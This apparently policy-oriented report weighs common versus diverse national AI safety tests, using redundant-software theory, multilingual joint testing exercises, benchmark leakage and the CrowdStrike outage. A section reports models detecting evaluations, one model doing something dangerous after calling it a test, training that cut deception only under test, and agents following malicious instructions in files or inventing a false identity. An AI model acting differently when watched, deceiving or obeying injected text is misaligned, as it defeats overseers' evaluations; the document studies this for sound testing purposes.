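Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together although their authors never meet. Some inputs are harder than others. For each input, they take the share of all possible programmers who would get it wrong. In AI testing, the equivalent is the share of all the tests an institute might write that would miss a particular dangerous model. Call this share θ. Two tests picked at random both miss that model with probability θ². Averaged over all dangerous models, this gives

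$$P(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

where *p* is the average miss rate. The variance is zero only if every dangerous model is equally hard to catch. In all other cases, the tests miss models together more often than independence would predict. The correlation between their misses is the variance divided by *p*(1 − *p*).

Tests can miss the same models even when their builders have not copied each other or used the same software. Suppose that 80 of 100 dangerous models are obvious enough for every test to catch, and that each test has an independent 50% chance of missing each of the other 20. On average, each test then misses 10 models, and any two tests both miss five, a quarter of the hard 20. The correlation between their misses is 0.44, which is the break-even value if pooling would halve the miss rate.

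A third or fourth test still helps. Each new test has an even chance of catching a hard model, so five tests would all miss only about six models in 1,000. The beta-factor model instead assumes that some misses have a shared cause that affects every test at once. If half of all misses are shared, the pairwise correlation is almost the same, at 0.47, but five tests all miss 50 models in 1,000. Governments therefore need more than a pairwise correlation to decide how many separate tests to pay for. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single coefficient could capture how programs fail together.

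In their model, majority voting can also make a miss more likely. If 60% of possible tests would miss a particular AI model, five testers who decide by majority will miss it 68% of the time, and adding testers raises that figure. If any single alarm is enough to trigger action, each extra tester makes a miss less likely.

All this assumes that the teams work in much the same way and find the same things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If method A and method B have different patterns of difficulty, the variance becomes a covariance:

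$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance between two tests' miss rates can be negative, which means both tests miss the same model less often than independent tests would. Suppose half of all dangerous models reveal their abilities in typed answers and the other half only when they use software tools. A typed test misses 2% of the first group and 18% of the second, and a test with tools does the reverse. Each test misses 10% of the models overall. If misses are independent within each group, both tests miss only 0.36% of the models, compared with 1% for fully independent tests. Two typed tests would both miss 1.64%.

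Littlewood and Miller showed only that this is possible in theory, and the gain depends on whether the two methods struggle with different cases. But the case for using different methods is much stronger than the case for only keeping the teams apart, because separation does nothing about what everyone finds hard. It also gives a coordinator a role, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes Littlewood and Miller's model as one in which a higher design authority requires the teams to work differently. For certain systems in which one correct version is enough, Littlewood and Miller worked out the best way to divide methods among the versions. Danger tests work like this when governments act on any single alarm. Littlewood and Miller found no such simple rule for majority voting among three versions.

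Industrial experience doesn't show how much building programs separately helps. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, knew of no catastrophic failure from a software design fault in the safety-critical systems that used diverse programs, including several Airbus models, but they thought there was too little data to say how much of this was due to diversity. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements. AI institutes would face the same difficulty, since teams kept apart can't warn each other about a badly worded question.

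A small change to the input is sometimes enough to avoid a failure. Littlewood and colleagues describe a study that reused the 27 students' programs, in which researchers reran each failed program on a slightly altered input. The chance that it failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Similarly, rewording a test question takes little effort and will probably catch some problems that the original wording missed, but not those missed for a deeper reason.

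### The same problem, given to AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) replaced the students with five AI coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor, and gave them the original specification. Between them the agents used 23 models, and each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases. Ron and colleagues ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs, as Knight and Leveson had done with theirs. The expected count and the 1986 averages in this table follow from Knight and Leveson's published figures.

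| | 27 programs by students, 1986 | 48 programs by AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Most failures by one program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | 37 | 131 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but voting cut their average failures by only a factor of three, compared with 19 for the students. Even the factor of three overstates the benefit of voting, because one bad program accounts for more than half of the agents' failures. Without it, the average program failed about 173 times, not much more than the average voting group of three.

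Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many of the programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger when the points lie almost in a line. The mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several agents.

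Ron and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of programs' failures, which is the quantity used in the break-even formula. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once, which makes 210 pairs. In 121 of those pairs the correlation was exactly 1, meaning that both programs failed on the same inputs and neither could catch the other's failures. Using different agents helped only a little, as the correlation was 1 in 55% of pairs from different agents and 65% of pairs from the same agent.

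This is far above any plausible break-even point, so for the programs that failed, one better program would usually have helped more than adding a second one. But more than half the programs never failed, and pairing a faulty program with one of those gives complete protection. Three randomly chosen programs had no failures after voting in 68% of cases, compared with 56% for a single program. Ron and colleagues conclude that voting among AI-written programs is useful even though the programs do not fail independently.

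The study used only one problem, and each agent attempted it once with each model and language. Since the problem has been public for decades, the models may also have learned the same wrong solution from the same source.

A second study used far more problems. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, some small or fairly old, on 224 programming-contest problems. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic checks, then compared single programs with groups that voted on each test case. On average, 88% of single programs passed all the tests, against 91% of groups of five. The groups achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

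Changing the model helped more than changing the programming language, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. An institute that gives the same LLM judge several differently worded prompts is therefore probably getting something close to one opinion. The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, which is worrying because safety testing is largely about unusual cases. The 44% is a share of a possible gain, not a correlation, so it can't be compared with the break-even figure.

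### Models that give the same wrong answer

Marking an answer is a different task from writing a program, and there is more direct evidence on how language models err when they answer questions. Kim and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. If models picked among the wrong answers at random, two wrong models would agree on a third of questions with four options. Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often two models' answers agree than their accuracy alone would predict. Both groups found that models from different companies share wrong answers more often than their error rates predict.

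Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, notes that Goel and colleagues saw this as a threat to the whole idea of using models to oversee models. If they are right, countries that all upgrade to the best available judge will gradually lose the variety they had. But Nogueira and colleagues found that, on code, stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. They compared only twelve models and adjusted for how often each one failed, so the two results may not conflict. It is too early to assume that models' mistakes always become more alike as the models improve.

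Goel and colleagues also reported that LLM judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. The effect on a danger test depends on what the judge is marking. A judge that marks chemistry answers for correctness will give too much credit if it makes the same factual errors as the model, which leads to a false alarm. When the task is to mark whether replies are harmful, a similar judge will let dangerous replies through because it misclassifies the same ones as harmless. This second error is more serious, and ten countries using similar judges could all make it.

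Separate ownership does not prevent shared failures. Ghanem points out that two organisations can be technically, managerially and financially independent, as a widely used standard for checking software requires, and still license the same model or train on the same public data. Cohen and colleagues traced some shared errors to gaps in the training data and prove that such errors can be hard to remove. In the worst case, each further tenfold cut in the chance that all the models fail together requires roughly the same additional amount of independent data.

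*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) bears on which differences between judges are worth having. Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared each pair of models by compressing their answers together, as in a zip file. If two answers share a lot of structure, the combined file is hardly longer than the file for one answer alone. They then removed the part of the result that answer length and letter frequencies could explain. What remains depends on how a model puts its text together, regardless of what the text means.

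On all ten benchmarks tested, pairs of models that differed more by this measure were less likely to choose the same wrong answer. The effect is modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between pairs. Groups of five models chosen to differ in this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. Once this measure was held fixed, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors, so two judges that express different opinions may still have the same blind spots.

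An institute could use this method to choose judges with little extra work, since it needs only ordinary answers to ordinary prompts. But the method only ranks pairs of judges and does not show whether any pair is good enough. The results from Tieman and Markou, Kim and colleagues, and Goel and colleagues cannot be compared directly with the break-even correlation, which depends on how often two tests are both wrong, not on whether they choose the same wrong answer. When judges can only pass or fail an answer, any two that are wrong about it must have given the same verdict.

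### How much sharing is too much

These findings also depend on how much agreement a researcher expects between independent models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the answers of 72 models to about 14,000 exam-style questions, using the methods of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues. Those methods allow for how accurate each model is but not for how hard each question is. Most models get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, so they will agree a good deal even if they have nothing in common. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

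Their second experiment makes that result less comforting. Nobody knows in advance which questions are hard, so researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models appeared to make mistakes independently, because any question they all got wrong looked hard. When they added models from other companies, some of which could answer those questions, the correlation between OpenAI's models reappeared. They write that "measuring monoculture is hard precisely when monoculture exists." They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

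Much of this dispute doesn't matter to a government deciding whether to pay for a second test. In the earlier example, 20 dangerous models in 100 are hard to catch, and each test has an even chance of missing each of them. Once a researcher adjusts for difficulty, the two tests' misses are independent, and the method used by Jo and colleagues would find no monoculture. But five dangerous models in 100 still get past both tests, five times as many as if all the models were equally hard to catch. The break-even formula should therefore use the correlation before adjusting for difficulty.

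The explanation does matter for choosing a remedy. If every LLM judge misreads a certain kind of chemistry answer but human chemists find it easy to mark, governments should add a human marker. If the chemists get it wrong too, a different marker won't help much, and the money is better spent on a more searching test. Governments can distinguish these cases only by including very different markers in the comparison. Ten institutes that compare only their own similar LLM judges would face the same limitation as the analysis of OpenAI's models, and could wrongly conclude that some answers are just hard to mark.

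### An experiment with national institutes

All this evidence comes from programs and exam questions, not from national tests for dangerous AI models. Governments could measure directly whether those tests fail independently, but only if someone already knew which models were dangerous.

1. An outside team prepares a large set of models. It trains a hidden ability or harmful tendency into most of them and leaves the rest harmless. The ability can be a safe stand-in, such as detailed knowledge of how to make an invented poison.
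2. The team divides the models at random into three groups, and six institutes test them all. For the first group, each institute writes whatever test it would have written anyway. For the second, a coordinator gives each institute a different method. For the third, all six pool the same total budget and build one common test.
3. Each institute seals its verdict before it sees anyone else's.
4. The outside team counts how many dangerous models each test missed, how many each pair missed and how many all six missed. It also counts the false alarms on harmless models.

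The institutes should build the common test last, because working together would spread ideas between teams. The seals also protect independence. As Ghanem points out, a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. The Network's advice to compare early results with published scores is sensible in daily work but would spoil this experiment.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether coordinated differences do better than separation alone, as Littlewood and Miller's theory suggests. The third group would show how much better a pooled test is, which nobody has yet measured. If the common test missed fewer dangerous models than the six separate tests used together, that would seriously weaken the case for keeping national tests different. A single common test would be hard to justify if it missed one dangerous model in 20 while six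 deliberately different tests used together missed one in 500, unless the six raised far more false alarms.

The main obstacle is the number of models needed. To be 99% confident that fewer than one dangerous model in 100 gets past all six tests, the organisers would need a group of about 460 dangerous models with no joint miss. Correlations are also hard to estimate precisely. If two tests each miss one model in ten and both miss the same 20 out of 400, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7, a range that includes the break-even point. Averaging over the fifteen pairs of institutes would narrow the range somewhat. The outside team could produce hundreds of models by lightly retraining a few open-weight ones, but models with the same origin resemble each other, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

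A smaller study could start at once with answers that institutes already have in their logs. Every institute's usual grader could mark the same thousand answers, and human experts could mark them separately. This would measure the correlation between graders at little cost, but not the correlation between questions or between elicitation methods. Ghanem also suggests testing whether a checker misses flaws created by a particular AI system more often than flaws from other sources. He calls the ratio of the two rates the coincident-failure ratio. A value of 1 means that the system and its checker fail independently, and a higher value means that they share blind spots.

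Even the full experiment would probably make national tests look more independent than they are. The outside team can plant only dangers it has thought of, and a danger nobody has thought of will be missing from every institute's test.

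## What shared AI tests and graders have missed

Rereading a model's answers after a test can reveal ordinary misses, but not dangers that nobody has thought of. Members of the Network have done this together in three joint exercises, which the UK AI Security Institute dates to November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In the second and third, they shared questions and LLM judges across countries, and native speakers checked the judges' verdicts. These two exercises provide the most direct evidence so far of what shared tests miss.

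### One judge, ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested whether models' safeguards hold outside English. Singapore's institute gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts per language. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and native speakers then marked the answers themselves.

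| Language | Answers on which judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less in each |

The AI judge's most common mistake was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a named address and asked whether he could use it for a DNA test. The model explained what such a test requires and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning. The human reviewer rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test. The judge made this kind of mistake in several languages, including English, so any institute that relied on it would have made it too.

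The human verdicts are not perfect either. Most languages had few reviewers, and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw an answer again. Reviewers may also have agreed with the judge too readily. After feedback from this exercise, the organisers of the next one kept the judges' verdicts off the reviewers' main worksheet to avoid influencing them.

Despite the low rate of disagreement, Canada's institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, complained that the judge accepted answers that encouraged wrongdoing as long as they gave no detailed steps. It also found a fault in the test. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model that helped a Canadian user copy the poem would have failed the test for doing something legal.

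### Judging agents is harder

One of the third exercise's two parts tested agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools for jobs such as sending email. Two other models judged what the agents did. Depending on the language, the better judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41%. In Telugu, both disagreed with the reviewers on 35 to 40% of tasks, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

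One task told an agent to pose as a salesperson and give a customer a payment code. According to the reviewers, both agents carried out the harmful request in full, in English and in Telugu. One judge marked this as a failure in English but a pass in Telugu.

Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel out in the overall rates. Japan's institute compared one judge's verdicts with its own reviewers' for each type of task. When users made openly malicious requests in English, the reviewers rated one agent's behaviour safe 49% of the time, and the judge rated it safe 66% of the time. When the user was harmless but a file or web page contained malicious instructions, the reviewers rated it safe 66% of the time, and the judge only 26%. So the judge would have missed dangers in the first group and raised false alarms in the second.

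Some of these errors may have come from the shared instructions to the judges, which asked them first to work out whether a task was malicious. Misreading the task was one of the main reasons judges and people disagreed. For example, the judges treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. France's institute noticed that the organisers already knew whether each task was malicious, so it wrote instructions that left the question out. It tried them in only one full run with a different model, so it isn't clear how many errors the change would prevent.

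### A wrong file name and a broken connection

The other part of the third exercise tested hacking. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the same two public benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks), on two open models, called E and F in the report. In each task, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking a code. The models had ten attempts at each task.

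Intercode's Task 79 asks the agent to break an encryption scheme, but its instructions refer to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file is called "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues blame this mistake for four failures in ten attempts. In Task 7, the agent tried to download a file, but its virtual computer could not find the internet address. The researchers opened the same file in an ordinary browser. Both models failed Task 7 on all ten attempts.

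A keyword search of the Intercode logs found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. These signs don't prove that the faults caused the failures, because the tasks could still be solved in other ways and a better model might have done so. A separate automated scan found internet failures in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest tasks and in very few easy ones. The faulty connection may have made those tasks hard, or the agents may have tried the internet only when stuck.

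The three institutes found the cause of the zeros on Task 7 by reading what the agents had done. If they had exchanged only their scores, the zeros would have looked like solid agreement.

The exercise also produced advice that soon went out of date. The two models gained almost nothing when the token limit was raised from 2.5 million to 5 million, and were already improving little by 1 million. UK AISI later found that newer models could handle much longer hacking tasks with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Seah and colleagues had warned that stronger models might need more tokens, but an institute that copied the token limit and ignored the warning would now badly underestimate the best models' abilities.

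Despite its many contributors, the report contains a mistake. Its detailed results show that a more random setting made Model E perform worse and hardly affected Model F, but its summary of the main findings swaps the two models.

### Who found the faults

The exercises support both sides of the argument about common tests. Shared questions, software and judges exposed everyone who used them to the same faults, but the participants discovered those faults because they worked together. Canada's Telugu speakers could see that a judge had passed answers in Telugu that it failed in English because both versions came from the same test. They could not have made that comparison if every country had written its own questions.

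Sharing a test therefore seems much safer than sharing a verdict, as long as each country reads a good number of the answers itself. Reading them takes time, since two agents attempting 156 tasks produced 312 records in each language, many of them long. It also takes reviewers with the right background, and the Network's members could supply only some of these. Canada reviewed the Telugu results and Singapore the Hindi ones, because India is not a member.

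### Are newer judges better?

The two models in the multilingual exercise date from 2024, and the agents and judges in the other exercise are at least 17 months old. More recent studies of judges have found mixed results.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested six LLM judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The four researchers had all worked on the joint exercises. They translated 356 questions and answers into five other languages and checked whether each judge's safety verdicts stayed the same. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judges scored between 0.37 and 0.80 on questions about violence and crime. Five of the six judges scored between 0.09 and 0.58 on advice in regulated fields such as finance and on automated decisions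 about people.

The sixth, GPT-4o-mini, which had also written those advice answers, gave all of them the same safety verdict in every language. Its verdicts were perfectly consistent but gave no information about which answers were safer. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by calling most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in such fields. Governments that choose a common judge therefore also choose its standard of safety. The study did not use human markers, so it can't show which judge was right.

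Studies that did compare judges with people, using a similar scale, are more encouraging. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.64 between GPT-4o and human reviewers on a sample of 3,000 answers, mostly in South Asian languages. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports 0.81 to 0.84 for a simple choice between safe and unsafe in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two recent judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, although the sample had only 80 items. Judges have probably improved at recognising obvious harm, including in some of the languages that caused trouble in 2025.

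But in both South Asian studies, the human reviewers followed much the same marking guidelines as the AI judge. Their agreement therefore shows that they and the judge applied the guidelines in the same way, not that the guidelines were sound. In the nerve-agent example, human markers told to withhold credit from any answer without numbered steps would have agreed perfectly with the defective judge. Reviewers need to be free to call an answer dangerous even when it would not count as dangerous under the marking scheme.

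*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used language models as judges in several languages or in languages with little training data. Human checking was often inadequate, and only one paper combined verdicts from several different judges.

### Tests that start in English

Even a good judge can assess only a model's answers to the prompts in the test. Of the 699 prompts in the multilingual exercise, 651 came from two English-language benchmarks and 48 from a Japanese one. Translating the prompts into Kiswahili showed whether a model's safeguards worked in that language, but did not add any harms that Kenyans might have included.

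Even a translated test reveals more failures than the English original. Korea's institute compared 239 pairs of results from the agent exercise, each for the same task in English and Korean. Agents passed 112 of the tasks in English but failed 50 of those in Korean, while the reverse happened only nine times. An English test alone would therefore have missed 30% of the 168 failures in Korean. Some of these failures were not dangerous, since an agent could also fail by refusing or botching a harmless task.

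In the best example, which involved three countries, Kenya had written a task in which a fake customer-service agent asks someone to change the PIN for M-Pesa, a mobile-money service, through a fraudulent link. Both AI agents tested refused the task in English, but Canada's reviewers found that both had carried it out in Telugu. Finding this required a Kenyan's knowledge of local fraud and someone who could read Telugu.

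English was not always the safest language. In the multilingual exercise, both models protected privacy worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 percentage points. In the agent exercise, there was no consistent pattern across languages. Gaikwad argues that tests reflect the blind spots of the English speakers who write them, but accepts that this theory would be in doubt if the harms that English tests miss were scattered at random across languages and countries. The agent results point slightly in that direction. Randomly scattered harms would still be a reason to test in many languages, but a weaker reason to think that outsiders must write the questions.

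Agents may also look safer in some languages than they are. Canada's Farsi reviewers found that agents often started a harmful task but failed to finish it because they couldn't operate the tools in Farsi. The reviewers expect agents to become more dangerous in Farsi as they become more capable.

Governments could try to fill the gaps by adding harms to the tests as reports come in from real use. Gaikwad thinks this has helped. In 2023, researchers got harmful answers from GPT-4 79% of the time by prompting it in languages other than English, while his own experiment on a different model got them 9% of the time. But he points out that databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news in English. If allied governments build a common list of incidents from the same sources, it will also miss incidents reported only in other languages.

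A very different checking tool can seem to solve the problem only because it flags almost everything. Canada's reviewers ran the Telugu prompts through Granite Guardian, a small model that screens requests for harm, and it flagged 96.5% of those on sensitive information. They suggested using it as an extra safeguard. However, 50 of the 79 tasks in that category came from users with no bad intent, so it must have flagged nearly all of those too. Its warnings were therefore not much use for telling harmful requests from harmless ones in that category.

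### How a popular benchmark wore out

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test of how well AI models repair faults in real software. A model gets a description of each of 500 faults, and automated checks decide whether its repairs work. OpenAI released the test in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, after three software engineers had reviewed each problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the group's earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the problems still had errors.

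That estimate was too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that one of the company's older models often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious defects in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 alone make up 16% of the whole benchmark. The most common defect was that the checks required a detail the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, so working repairs failed.

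The benchmark had also leaked. Its problems come from public software projects, which AI developers use to train models. OpenAI used one model to test three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorised material. All three could reproduce the official repair for some tasks, or details of the problem text. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included a parameter that the checks required but the task description omitted, which it had memorised from the software's release notes.

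These two problems partly hid each other, because faulty checks lowered the scores and leaked answers raised them. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked believable and would have given a reader no reason to suspect either problem.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then it had audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied answers from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench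 Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, found that 15 to 24% of the tasks could not be solved. The auditor reported this to the benchmark's maintainers and got no reply.

Developers benefit from a low score on a bioweapons test, so governments should not expect them to look as hard for correct answers wrongly marked as incorrect as they would on a test where they want a high score. Governments would have to pay for that audit themselves, ideally starting with the questions that capable models keep getting wrong.

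If the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge leak, a model that has memorised the answers would seem more dangerous than it is, and the test would miss dangerous knowledge in a model trained to refuse those questions.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also lose its value when models detect that they are being tested, because a model that behaves well only during tests will pass however carefully people mark its answers.

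*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The team, which included two researchers from UK AISI, collected 413 records from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked each model which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would correctly pick out the test between 76 and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest did best.

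This is close to an upper limit, because the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may never otherwise think about whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues also found that questions that worked well for one model could work poorly for another, so they chose a separate set for each. A government that used one standard set would underestimate some models' ability to recognise a test.

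It's less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control simulated robots, looked for signs that the models suspected a test in their visible reasoning about hazardous tasks. These signs appeared in 19% of cases where the model gave a single reply and 6% of those where it controlled the robot step by step. Most came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the cases where it seemed suspicious and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the most obviously hazardous tasks may also look most like tests. In another case, a model wrote that it was probably in a test where it ought to refuse, but then did the dangerous thing.

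*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much the same as usual when they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who would not issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognise the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses a method of training models not to deceive people. It reduced deception in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

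Recognising a test can even make a model look worse. In the Network's agent exercise, one agent invented a false identity for an official application and remarked that such simulations should be used responsibly. It might have refused if it had thought the application was real.

If ten governments use the same public benchmark, a model that can recognise it as a test can do so in all ten evaluations. But using ten different benchmarks may not help much, because the models in *EvalDetectBench* recognised many kinds of test. Governments would probably gain more from a few tests that closely resemble real use, such as ones based on genuine conversations.

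### A result that would count against common tests

The joint exercises can't show whether different national tests would have missed less, because no group of countries tested the same models with a separate test for each country. Besides the experiment with planted dangers, allied institutes could compare the two approaches on ordinary recent models. One group of institutes would run a common test, and each institute in a second group would run its own, with the same total budget for each group. Reviewers from several countries would then check every reported danger without knowing which test found it.

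The important figure is how many confirmed dangers only one approach found. If the national tests found 30 that the common test missed, and the common test found 10 that all the national tests missed, that would be strong evidence that common tests miss more. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 450 trials if the two approaches were equally good. A split of 22 to 18 would be little evidence either way, and 10 to 30 would favour the common test.

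For the comparison to be fair, thirty harmful answers that exploit the same weakness should also count as only one danger. The two sides should raise similar numbers of false alarms, since a test that flags everything will always appear to find more. If nearly all of the extra 30 came from one country's test, it might make sense to add that test to the common one.

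## Does shared defensive software raise or lower the risk?

The main worry about sharing defensive software is that one flaw may let an attacker in everywhere the software is used. Security engineers have argued about this since September 2003, when seven of them published a critique of Microsoft's dominance of personal computing.

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, had attacked millions of Windows machines and spread fast because the machines were so alike. A spare computer helps when the first one breaks down by chance, but an attack that gets into the first will also get into an identical spare. Geer and colleagues concluded that only a different kind of computer would limit the damage.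 A trade association that had opposed Microsoft in competition cases published the paper, but the argument applies equally to free software or to a tool that governments build themselves.

### When sameness helps

Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, thought this was too simple. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), they argue that a monoculture is a sensible defence if software automatically introduces small differences between the copies. They had studied the question for the US Air Force, which was about to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Their workshop findings, in Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), divide attacks into three kinds. The last column of this table applies these kinds to AI.

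| Kind of attack | What the attacker exploits | Effect of using one common system | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes by whoever set the system up | Fewer openings, because experts can set up one configuration carefully | An institute forgets to switch on a filter for some languages |
| Technology | Errors in the software itself | More damage, because the same error is everywhere | A common filter fails to recognise a certain kind of request |
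| Trust | Machines that trust other machines in their group | Fewer ways in than with a mixture of systems | An intruder at one institute uses its login to alter a shared repository |

Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead, mainly because they believed attackers most often got in through configuration mistakes. They had no figures to confirm this. They also expected attackers to turn to software errors once the easy mistakes were gone.

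Their remedy for those errors is automated diversity, which randomly varies how each copy of a program arranges its memory. An attack written for one copy will then usually crash another instead of taking control of it. But a crash is still an outage, which can be serious in a hospital or an air force. Randomization also can't correct a flaw in a standard itself, since every copy that follows the standard correctly will have the same flaw.

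Whether a mixture of systems is safer also depends on how many must fail before serious harm follows. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance each year of breaching any given system. If three countries all use the same one, there is a 10% chance that attackers breach all three countries. If they use three different systems with independent flaws, that chance drops to 0.1%, but the chance of at least one breach rises to 27%. The average number of countries breached is 0.3 a year in both cases. Different systems are therefore safer when countries can help each other through an outage, but riskier when a single breach gives attackers everything they want.

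### A defence that crashed its users' computers

The American company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches for intruders from inside the core of a computer's operating system. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the company, not an attack, caused what GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) calls potentially one of the largest IT outages in history.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software compares what a computer is doing with patterns of suspicious behaviour, which the company sends out in small configuration files. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files crashed Windows.

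1. In February 2024 the company released a version of Falcon with a new type of pattern. The definition of this type had 21 fields, but the program supplied values for only 20.
2. Nobody noticed, because the test files and the first few real ones had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never looked for the missing value.
3. On 19 July a new file required a specific value in the 21st field. An automatic checker approved it, because the checker relied on the same definition and expected 21 values.
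4. On each computer, the program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory, and brought Windows down.

The new pattern type had passed automated tests, a stress test and several months of use on customers' machines. None of these seemingly separate checks could expose the fault, because they all used a wildcard in the same place.

The update hit about 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). But many belonged to organisations that other people depend on. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that 298 of the Fortune 500 companies and 43 of the 50 US states used CrowdStrike. Tully, Rao and colleagues scanned hospital networks over the internet and detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals (*Patient Care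 Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025). The affected services included systems for viewing medical images and monitoring unborn babies. ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* gives one estimate that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly.

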